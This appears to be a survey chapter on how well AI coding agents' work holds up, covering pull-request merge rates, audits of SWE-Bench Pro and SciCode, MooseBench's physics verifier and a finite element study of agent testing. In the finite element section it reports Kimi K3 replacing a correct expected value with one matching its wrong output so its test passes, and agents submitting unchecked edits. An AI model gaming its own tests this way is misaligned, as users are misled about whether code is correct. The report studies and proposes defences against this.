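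This order matches the claim, but it could also arise if maintainers review documentation fixes less closely than performance changes. The higher merge rate for documentation would then partly reflect a lower standard.

The percentages also depend on how researchers select and average the pull requests. The two studies report overall acceptance rates for Copilot of 68% and 45%, respectively. The ranking of task types is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

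For performance improvements, the repository mattered more than these differences between tasks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) grouped 941 performance pull requests by how often the repository had previously merged agents' work. Maintainers accepted 33% where the earlier merge rate was at most 40%, and 84% where it was above 90%. That gap is 51 percentage points, compared with 29 between chores and performance work. Acceptance also rose with experience of the same agent, from 37% in repositories that had no earlier pull requests from that agent to 70% in those that had merged at least 20.

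This pattern may arise because experienced teams have learned which tasks to give an agent or write clearer instructions. Some may also merge with less scrutiny. The merge rate alone does not show whether a team uses agents well or checks their work poorly.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Many rejections of agents' work had little to do with wrong code. Some projects had moved on before the maintainers reached a decision, and some changes were too complex to review easily. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) surveys earlier work, including a study in which researchers labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most had been abandoned by reviewers, had duplicated other work, or had failed builds or tests. Another study in the survey looked only at rejected pull requests with review comments and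 found that functional failures were the main problem.

A merge rate can mislead in both directions because maintainers close some correct changes and merge some faulty ones. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews each, while Codex's received 1.39. Codex had the higher acceptance rate, 77.9% against 68.0%, but its tasks may have been simpler or its reviewers less strict.

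### Current repository benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same tasks and tests. SWE-Bench Pro was intended to succeed SWE-bench Verified, which lost much of its value once models had memorised parts of it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that solutions to the benchmark's tasks average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 led with scores of about 23%.

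The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while software engineers in a separate review counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

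Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked for details missing from the request, and others had instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. In a third group, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

The audit makes the 80.3% score hard to interpret. The score corresponds to about 587 solved tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 to 105 tasks that the reviewers considered broken. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, but the AI-assisted review named weak tests as the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers did so in about 69. For the other passes, the model may have inferred the unstated requirement from nearby code or remembered the original solution. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

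Scores have continued to rise. In November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026) listed a company-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Scale AI runs every model in the same harness for its own ranking, where the best result was 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The two scores come from different models and harnesses, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of either the model or the harness.

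DeepSWE, the source of the ABS task, avoids several of SWE-Bench Pro's faults. The company Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks for 91 active repositories, and the solutions have not been added to the public code. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the tests check what the software does, not how the agent built it. The agents work without internet access. Solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those for SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

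On DeepSWE 1.1, the current version of the benchmark, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has a Pass@1 of 79.0%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 74.3% and GPT-6 Astra 74.1% (LLM Reference, *DeepSWE 1.1*, results as of November 2026). One task is worth almost a percentage point, so the order of these models means little. The scores are still strong evidence that agents succeed at routine integration work, because the agents solved about three-quarters of a set of long tasks whose solutions were not public.

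### Passing the tests and being worth merging

Even good tests check only what a program does. Maintainers also have to read the code, fit it into the rest of the project and keep it working for years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much these further demands matter in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

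The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure to allow for inconsistency among reviewers. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the share of tasks on which a model produced a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points lower than its benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

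Some of the rejected patches were correct but verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they had all passed the tests. The maintainers could find these silent errors in ordinary software by reading the patches, which was manageable because the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code. Each model had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR suggested that better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its rejections were more about style and less about function than those of some earlier models.

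The gap persisted in some newer models. Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate, which measures whether the solution works, and a "tasteful" rate, which also reflects design and code quality. The July 2026 scores in the table come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026). The last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic solve rate.

| Model | Solution works | Solution works and is well designed | Share of working solutions that are well designed |
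|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first for working code and last for code that is also well designed. A team that chose an agent by test results alone could therefore have more code to rewrite.

Cognition, the company behind the Devin agent, built the FrontierCode benchmark because existing benchmarks rewarded code that passed tests but would not last in a real project, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, it added instructions to follow the repository's conventions, reuse existing functions and avoid unnecessary complexity. A maintainer might not think to write these requirements down, so part of the gap between working code and mergeable code may come from incomplete specification.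 Agents still have plenty of room to improve on the newer FrontierCode 2.0, but their scores are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

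## Simulation code that runs but solves the wrong problem

A new simulation often has neither the working program that a migration starts from nor the tests that come with a benchmark repair, so a user may accept it once it runs and draws a believable picture. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such simulations solve a different problem from the one requested.

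The MooseBench benchmark contains 220 requests in everyday engineering language, covering heat conduction, elastic and plastic deformation, flow through porous rock, and phase changes inside materials. Experts wrote a reference file for each request to specify what the simulation should solve. Nearly half of the requests concern heat conduction, a standard subject, so the benchmark tests whether a model builds the requested problem more than whether it can handle unusual physics.

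### How a MOOSE file states its equations

MOOSE is an open-source program for simulating several physical effects at once. It uses the finite element method, which divides an object into small cells and approximates the solution in each. Users write an input file that lists the parts of the problem, rather than programming the solver.

In one MooseBench request, a substance spreads through a square with sides of 1 metre. Its diffusivity D is 0.1 m²/s. The concentration c is zero along the left edge, 1 mol/(m²s) flows in through the right edge, and the top and bottom are sealed. The square starts empty, and the simulation covers two seconds. The equation is:

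∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c)

MOOSE works with the weak form of this equation. To derive it, one multiplies the equation by a test function ψ, integrates over the square and integrates the diffusion term by parts:

∫ ψ ∂c/∂t dA + ∫ D ∇ψ·∇c dA − ∫ ψ q ds = 0

Here q is the inflow, and the last integral runs along the right edge. The solution has to satisfy this equation for every ψ that is zero on the left edge.

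Each integral corresponds to one entry in the input file. A `TimeDerivative` entry adds the first integral and a `MatDiffusion` entry adds the second. MOOSE calls these entries kernels. A `NeumannBC` entry adds the inflow, and a `DirichletBC` entry sets the concentration to zero on the left. The top and bottom need no entries, because MOOSE treats an edge without one as sealed.

That default means a forgotten boundary condition produces no error message. Other small changes to the file can also give a valid simulation of the wrong problem, as the exact solutions for this square show:

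| Problem that the file describes | Concentration at the right edge after 2 seconds (mol/m³) |
|---|---|
| The requested one | 5.0 |
| Diffusivity of 1 instead of 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Steady state instead of the first two seconds | 10.0 |
| No entry for the right edge | 0 |

An empty square would make most users suspicious, but the other two wrong files give a concentration that rises smoothly from left to right, as the correct file does.

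### Reading the equations back

Because the entries correspond to known terms, a program can work out from the file which equations MOOSE will solve. The verifier that Song and colleagues built looks up each kernel in a table and records its term, coefficient, variable and region. It also records the boundary and initial conditions, the size of the object, the time span, and whether the problem is steady or changes with time. It then compares this list with the list from the expert's file. It doesn't run the solver or use a language model's judgement.

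Every comparison has one of three results: satisfied, violated or unresolved. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. If the file contains an entry that the table lacks, the verifier reports it as unresolved. It also recognises some equivalent files. For example, it treats two diffusion kernels with coefficients of 0.04 and 0.06 as equivalent to one with 0.1.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the expert files. They made 962 changes that left the physics intact, such as renaming a variable or splitting a term in two, and the verifier's verdict never changed. A simpler program that compared the files entry by entry would have raised 742 false alarms. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these. It accepted none of the other 27, but either left them unresolved or could not turn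 them back into equations.

They then ran some of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites gave the original solution, and 75 of the 80 comparable changes to the physics gave a different one.

A revision corrected the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 expert reference files. MOOSE treats a positive reaction coefficient as consumption, so a wrong sign makes a substance build up when it should decay, or the reverse. Experts evidently make silent errors in this format too, and if any remain in the references, the verifier would penalize a model that got the physics right.

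### How many of the running files were wrong

Three models wrote their files directly from the requests in May 2026. The GPT-6 models in the table wrote theirs in November, after listing the equations and conditions to use.

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Met every check | Unresolved | Violated the expert specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
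| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

A file counted as running if MOOSE finished, began solving before the first error, or went two seconds without an error. This definition is generous, but even among the first three models' files that ran to completion, 39–56% violated the specification.

These figures give a rough value for f, the share of wrong answers that a check lets through, when the only check is whether the file runs. If we count every file that failed to run as wrong and leave out the unresolved ones, GPT-6 Sol wrote 174 wrong files, of which 77 failed to run and 97 ran, so f is about 0.56. For GPT-6.1 Terra, f is about 0.31. Running the files catches many mistakes, but far too few to justify trusting the files that run.

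Wrong coefficients were the most common fault, appearing in 104 of the 180 faulty files from the first three models. Wrong boundary conditions appeared in 83 files, wrong initial conditions in 24, and terms that were wrong, missing or extra in 30. Many files had more than one fault. Only seven differed from the reference solely in the size of the object or the time span.

An incomplete specification does not easily explain all of the coefficient errors, because the models had instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never to substitute 1.0 or another default. The frequency explanation fits better where a model used a common default anyway, although a model could also get a coefficient wrong by misapplying MOOSE's sign rules.

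To test whether violations changed the answer, Song and colleagues chose 98 requests before generating any files, ran the three models' versions and compared the results with the reference solutions. Only 120 of the 294 files finished and allowed a fair comparison. Among these, 56 of the 63 with a violation were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of the 48 that met every check. The median error was about 0.004% for the files that passed and 193% for those with a violation, which is worse than the 100% error that a solution of zero everywhere would give.

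Two of the passing files were also off by about 100%. Their equations were right, but their cells were several times wider than a thin layer where the concentration changed sharply. The verifier doesn't check the cells. A test with finer cells would probably have exposed the problem, but it can't reveal a missing term, as the heated rod showed, so a user needs both checks.

These error rates do not apply to current coding agents. Each model wrote one file in one reply, without running it or looking anything up, and the GPT models had their reasoning switched off. With reasoning and tools, agents could consult MOOSE's documentation, compare a file with the request and test simple cases. The esoteric-language experiments showed how large the difference between single replies and agents can be, but those agents were told how many hidden tests their code passed. An agent that only checks whether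 its MOOSE file runs can still miss these errors, because files containing them also run.

### Feedback from a misread request

The verifier can also help a model repair its file, but in normal use there is no expert reference to compare the file with. Song and colleagues therefore had seven models turn each request into a structured list of terms, conditions and coefficients. Each model wrote a file from the request and this list, and then had one chance to correct it. In one version of the experiment the model checked its own work, and in another it received the verifier's report of differences between the file and the list.

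The report helped GPT-6 Sol more than a self-check did, but it made the files of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna worse because of errors in the models' lists. For example, a request might give a diffusivity of 0.1, which the model uses correctly in its file but lists as 1. The report flags the mismatch, and the model changes the correct value in the file to the wrong one. This happened in 30 of the 54 files that GPT-5.4 made worse after reading the report, but only twice with the self-check.

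After the report, more of GPT-5.4's files ran (143, up from 132), but the files matched the expert specification less well. Checking only whether they ran would have missed this decline.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the lists in stages and repeated the repairs. The scores below are for GPT-5.4, whose files scored 0.811 before any repair. A file scores 1 if it passes every check against the expert reference, and more serious mistakes lower the score more.

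| Share of the list's errors corrected | After a self-check | After the verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All that the software could match | 0.826 | 0.864 |

The self-check barely improved even with a correct list, while the report became steadily more useful. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna showed the same trend. In a separate test with the full expert specification, the report beat the self-check for all four models tested, including GPT-6 Sol.

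This result connects the checking and specification explanations, because a strict check can make code worse if it enforces the wrong requirements. The MenuGen fault came from a missing requirement, but in the diffusivity example the user stated the requirement and the model misread it, so a longer request would not necessarily help. Reviewing the model's list of equations and values before it writes the code might help, because the list is much shorter than a simulation and a specialist can compare it directly with the request.

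### Choosing a solver

A model can write the correct equation but choose an unsuitable method for solving it. A common difficulty is stiffness, which arises when part of a solution changes much faster than the part the user cares about.

The solution of u' = −1000u decays almost at once. Forward Euler, the simplest method, takes time steps of length h and multiplies u by 1 − 1000h at each step. With h = 0.01 this factor is −9, so the computed solution grows ninefold and changes sign at every step. Backward Euler divides u by 1 + 1000h instead, so the computed solution shrinks for any step length. Each step takes more computation because it usually requires solving an equation.

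*SciML Agents* (2025) tested whether models could choose correctly between stiff and non-stiff solvers. Its benchmark contains 1,000 ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change with a single variable such as time. The models had to write code that selected a solver, set error tolerances and checked stability. A second set contained problems that looked stiff until the algebra was simplified. For instance, u' = −1000u + 999u has large coefficients but reduces to u' = −u, which is not stiff.

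The experiments compared plain prompts with prompts that included specialist guidance, and standard models with models given further training on such problems. The preliminary conclusion was that careful prompting and further training could produce an agent that reliably solved simple equations.

Choosing the wrong solver is less likely to cause a silent error than choosing the wrong equation. On a stiff problem, a fixed-step method often diverges visibly, and an adaptive one may become very slow. Using a stiff solver where it isn't needed mostly wastes time. Loose error tolerances are more dangerous, because the program can finish normally with an inaccurate answer.

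### Crashes, wrong numbers and slow programs

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) records these kinds of failure separately on 645 problems with partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space and often in time. A program must first run and return output in the right format. Its error must then be no more than ten times that of a baseline solver, or within a small fixed allowance if that is larger, and it must take no more than three times as long as the baseline.

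For many of the reference answers, someone chooses a solution first and derives the problem from it. To test a solver for −u'' = f, for example, one can choose u = sin(πx), calculate f = π² sin(πx), and give the solver only f and the boundary conditions. The chosen u is then an exact, independent check on the solver's output.

The models wrote programs for the finite element libraries DOLFINx and Firedrake, which use Python, and deal.II, which uses C++. In the table, "feedback" means GPT-5.4 could submit up to three programs and was told how each attempt failed, but never saw the reference solution.

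| Library | Best result from one attempt | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 54.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| Firedrake | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| deal.II | 32.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 19.2% | 26.8% |

For most models, the most common failure was a program that didn't run or returned invalid output. Stronger models more often wrote programs that ran but were too inaccurate, an error that is harder to notice. With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs failed this way and 32.4% passed. This fits the pattern in the esoteric languages, where a model seemed to need some command of a language before it could write programs that ran but were wrong.

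Besides the programs that passed, another 35.1% of Gemini's deal.II programs were accurate but too slow to pass. In total, about two-thirds gave an acceptable solution, which might be good enough for a scientist who needs to run the simulation only once.

Unfamiliar library commands accounted for only part of the difficulty. When Gemini received a working program skeleton and had to fill in only the mathematical parts, its DOLFINx score rose by 2.2 points, to 56.3%. Some standard textbook problems were also hard. With DOLFINx, the best model solved only 34.4% of the problems involving the Stokes equations, which describe slow, thick fluids. These problems require compatible approximations for velocity and pressure, which makes them difficult however many examples exist.

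The gains from feedback may also be larger than a user would see with a new equation, because the feedback could include the stage at which a program failed, and only someone with a reference answer can tell an agent that its program ran but was inaccurate. *PDEAgent-Bench* attributes most of the improvement to fixing coding mistakes and found less progress on mathematical choices.

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, 2025) is a similar benchmark suite for fluid dynamics. Its three parts cover graduate-level questions (CFD-Query), numerical and physical reasoning (CFDCodeBench) and complete simulation workflows (FoamBench). The suite scores whether code runs, whether its solution is accurate and whether the numerical method converges.

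### SciCode before and after its corrections

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used test of scientific coding, seemed to show that models had stopped improving. Scientists wrote its 80 research problems, which cover physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem is divided into subproblems that build on one another. A model writes a Python function for every subproblem, and tests compare its output with stored answers. By July 2026 the leading models had stalled at solving about 60% of the subproblems.

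Most of that ceiling came from faults in the benchmark. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the 65 problems used for scoring and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the rest. Twelve models that had scored 45–60% on subproblems then scored 84–98%. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 58.2% to 98.3% and solved every part of 92.2% of the problems.

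The largest group of scientific defects, 77, involved conventions that the problems left open. One problem asked for a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. If Q's last column and R's last diagonal entry both change sign, the product stays the same, so both versions are valid. The test accepted only one, and the problem did not specify which. Models lost points because the specification was incomplete, not because they could not do the mathematics.

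Hu and colleagues reviewed all of the corrections themselves, so the new scores lack an outside check. They also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient, so the higher scores are less likely to come only from easier grading.

These scores depend on background notes in which an expert explains the science and often writes out the equations. Without the notes, models did noticeably worse:

| Model | Subproblems solved with notes | Whole problems solved with notes | Subproblems solved without notes | Whole problems solved without notes |
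|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 90.6% | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.2% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 57.8% |

The errors behind this drop often would not stop a program from running. In a problem about tiny particles held by light, each model had to derive a formula for the system's energy. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the optical trap, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in frequency, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled the stiffness. Each formula still produces numbers, and a user with only one formula would have no sign that it was wrong. Comparing the three would at least have shown that they disagreed.

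Another problem, which specified an unusual weak form for a finite element calculation, gives direct evidence for the frequency explanation. All three models replaced the weak form with the textbook version without noting the change. They used the right equations when the notes repeated them at the point where the models had to write the code. The first statement was complete, so the models' tendency to write the common version had overridden it. Repeating an unusual equation next to the relevant coding step is therefore an easy precaution.

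SciCode is now so easy for models given the notes that it no longer separates the best ones, and it does not test long tasks that require tools. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped it from its main index in October and added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks in a command-line environment. GPT-6 Astra leads with 63%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59%. A task counts as solved only if the agent's solution passes every test, so these scores do not distinguish crashes from silent errors.

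## How agents come to accept their own wrong numerical code

Most of the simulation programs in these benchmarks came from models that could not run them. A coding agent can run, test and revise its program, so it should catch many mistakes before submitting it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied why agents still submit wrong programs after testing them. They tested 15 models on 17 finite element analysis tasks, with five trials per task, and also ran six of the models as agents.

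### Seventeen finite element tasks

In the finite element method, which MOOSE also uses, the small cells are called elements and meet at points called nodes. Simple formulas called shape functions describe how a quantity such as temperature varies between an element's nodes. The program calculates how each element conducts heat or resists deformation, combines the results into one system of equations, and solves it for the values at the nodes.

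For example, the heated rod with k = 1 + x can be divided into two elements, each 0.5 long, with average conductivities of 1.25 and 1.75. They therefore carry 2.5 and 3.5 units of heat per degree of temperature difference. The heat entering the middle node must equal the heat leaving it, so 3.5(1 − u) = 2.5u and u = 0.5833. The correct code gave the same value earlier on a grid of two cells.

The tasks extend an earlier benchmark, *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), which has 33 exercises at the level of a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at writing the programs, solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts and 26 every time. The 17 newer tasks are harder and cover topics including metals that harden as they stretch, bending plates, vibrating structures and materials that separate along an interface.

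Each task gives the model a Python function to complete and a detailed description of its equations, inputs and outputs, so failures are less likely to come from an incomplete specification than they are with everyday requests. The evaluator runs the finished function on fixed inputs and compares the results with those of a reference implementation.

In the first part of the study, the models wrote each program in a single reply without running it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, with 32.9%.

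Success rates varied even more between tasks than between models. One task required a mesh of triangles on a disc using Delaunay triangulation, a standard method available in popular Python libraries. Fourteen of the 15 models solved it in all five trials. Another required the shape functions of the Specht triangle, a specialised element for bending plates, and their first and second derivatives. The models solved it in only 4 of 75 trials, two by Fable 5.1 and two by Gemini 4 Argon.

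The frequency explanation predicts this contrast, but the Specht formulas are also much more complicated than a call to a library. A related task shows where the difficulty lay. It asked for a complete program for a plate made of Specht triangles, and its three versions supplied different amounts of working code:

| Working code supplied with the task | Correct programs, of 75 |
|---|---|
| All five supporting functions | 73 |
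| The Specht shape functions only | 53 |
| None | 6 |

Giving the models one unusual component of the plate program raised the number of correct programs from 6 to 53. They could usually write the rest themselves. A scientist with a similar problem may therefore gain a lot by giving the agent a trusted routine for the one part that is rare in public code.

Hamdi and colleagues also asked the models to write tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty version they had assigned to it. The ranking differed considerably from the one for writing programs. GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6%, while Fable 5.1, the best at writing programs, scored 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third with 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its own programs were correct.

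Several models, including Astra, never produced correct Specht functions but wrote tests for them that scored 100%. This is possible because shape functions must take known values at the corners of the triangle, and a test can check those values without the full formulas. A program can pass such a test and still be wrong between the corners. A score of 100% means only that the tests caught the faults the researchers had chosen.

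### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The study estimated Pass@3 and Pass^3 from five trials using all ten possible groups of three. If three trials succeeded and two failed, every group contains at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

For c successes in five trials, the formulas are:

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10

Pass^3 = C(c, 3)/10

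Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n, which is zero if n is less than three.

| Successes in five trials | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These estimates are coarse for any single task and match its true Pass@3 and Pass^3 only when averaged over many sets of five trials. The study's scores are averages over all 17 tasks.

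The six models that worked as agents used two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which the researchers wrote, let a model run Python code and then submit a program if its latest run had ended without an error. OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, also provided files, a command line and internet access.

Running code helped more often than it hurt. Across the 102 combinations of model and task for each harness, SimpleAgent produced more successes than single replies in 41 and fewer in 12, while OpenHands produced more in 31 and fewer in 18. Some of the small changes are probably due to chance, since a model may succeed four times in one set of five trials and three times in the next. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved the most, with its success rate rising from 32.9% to 65.9% with SimpleAgent.

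Some losses occurred because the agent ran out of tokens before submitting anything. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single replies, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget in all five trials without a submission. Other losses came from wrong code. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five correct programs for a three-dimensional vibration problem in single replies, but submitted five wrong ones through OpenHands.

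Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent solved 96.5% of tasks in at least one of three runs (Pass@3) but 77.1% in all three (Pass^3). No model exceeded 78.8% on Pass^3 with either harness. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass^3 at about 38%. For a scientist who runs the agent once and trusts the result, the relevant measure is Pass@1, which was 85.9% for Opus 5 with SimpleAgent. Pass^3 is more relevant for a scientist who relies on the agent repeatedly.

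Agents show the same gap in ordinary software work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests them on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one run on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. Failures on numerical problems may be harder to notice, however.

### How the wrong programs passed

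The agents submitted 926 programs in the finite element study, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The researchers examined the record of each failed run and found that every agent had tested its work in some way. They sorted the weaknesses in this testing into six categories, and a single run could show several.

In 182 of the 249 cases (73.1%), the tests covered too few situations. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube with its edges along the coordinate axes, and the program passed but then failed on a distorted mesh. To handle a distorted cell, a program uses a matrix that relates the cell to an ideal cube. For a cube aligned with the axes, this matrix has only zeros off its diagonal, so swapping its rows and columns changes nothing. Code with that mistake would pass every test on the aligned cube, just as the faulty rod program gave the right answer when the conductivity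 was constant.

In 175 cases (70.3%), the agent accepted general properties as proof that the numbers were right. GLM-5.2 confirmed that its stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric and that the program responded properly when the whole object moved without deforming, but the program failed on a distorted mesh. A correct program must have these properties, but many wrong programs have them too. For example, if a program doubles every entry of a symmetric stiffness matrix, the matrix is still symmetric, but every displacement is half as large as it should be. Thin coverage and reliance on general properties occurred together in 137 cases.

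In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the expected answers used to test it shared a mistake. In one task, about a metal bar that hardens as it stretches, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter both in the program and when calculating the expected stresses for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

This could happen with the hardening modulus, H, which measures how much a metal's yield stress rises per unit of permanent strain. Because the metal also stretches elastically, with stiffness E, the slope of its stress–strain curve after yielding is EH/(E + H). With E = 200 and H = 50 in the same units, this slope is 40. An agent that mistakes H for the slope will use 50 in both the program and the test, so the two will agree exactly even though both are wrong.

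In 30 cases (12.0%), the agent had evidence of an error and explained it away. In one, Kimi K3 had calculated a correct expected stress for another hardening task, but its program produced a different value. Kimi K3 left the program unchanged and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of five benchmark checks.

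In another 15 submissions (6.0%), the agent changed its code after testing and never checked the changes. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed its tests, and the agent then changed how the program updated permanent strain. The new version reported a negative total, which is impossible for a quantity that can only accumulate. All but one of these 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which required the last run to succeed but did not require that run to use the submitted code. A harness could prevent this failure by submitting only the version that passed.

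In the remaining 11 cases (4.4%), the tests were too lenient to detect a meaningful error. In one, Luna's test allowed an error larger than the displacement it measured, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program failed all six benchmark checks.

Agents missed the errors in these cases more often because they tested too little than because their tests repeated the mistakes in their code. Repeated mistakes, a common explanation for silent errors, occurred in fewer than a third of the cases. The lack of testing suggests that asking an agent to test awkward inputs, such as distorted meshes or unusual loads, could help even without a second agent.

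The percentages don't measure how much such tests would help, because the study did not classify the testing behind correct submissions. Agents that got the right answer may have run tests that were just as limited. The most common label would also fit almost any wrong program that passed its tests, since a reviewer who knows the right answer can usually name a situation the tests left out.

Language models assigned the labels, using definitions that the researchers developed partly by reading more than 20 failed runs. Three models judged each case independently and agreed on the full set of labels in 104 of the 249 cases. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. The shares are therefore less certain than the examples, which show specific faults in individual programs.

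### A tester that cannot see the code

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two agents. Both received the task description, but they kept separate conversation histories. The coder wrote the program and could run it up to three times before handing over a version. The tester wrote tests from the task description and could run a compiled copy of the program, but could not read its source code.

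The tester kept its tests and reran them on every new version. It sent the coder the names of the failed tests and a written explanation of any problems, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester could approve the final submission. The coder could therefore no longer edit the program after its last test or change an expected answer to match the program's output.

In one run on a rubber-like material, Fable 5.1 wrote the code and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first program matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹, which would have reassured most users. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed 7 of the 15 tests.

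Its feedback led Fable to correct the tangent, the part of the program that estimates how the internal forces change when the material moves slightly, but four tests still failed. Astra then wrote a test that shifted the whole boundary by the same distance. The interior node should have moved by that distance too, but it ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's evaluation.

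Like the heat-flow test for the rod, the shifting test needs no exact solution to the original problem. Shape functions like these always add up to 1, so their derivatives must add up to 0. If they don't, the program calculates stretching in an object that has only moved. Checking a general property like this can therefore expose mistakes that violate it.

When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest values in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. In single replies, Pass^3 was 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra.

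The better arrangement paired the model with the lower single-reply score for writing programs with the model with the lower single-reply score for writing tests. It produced 79 correct programs out of 85, while the reverse arrangement produced 75. The difference is small, but it suggests that skill at writing tests in one reply is a poor guide to how well a model will investigate another agent's program.

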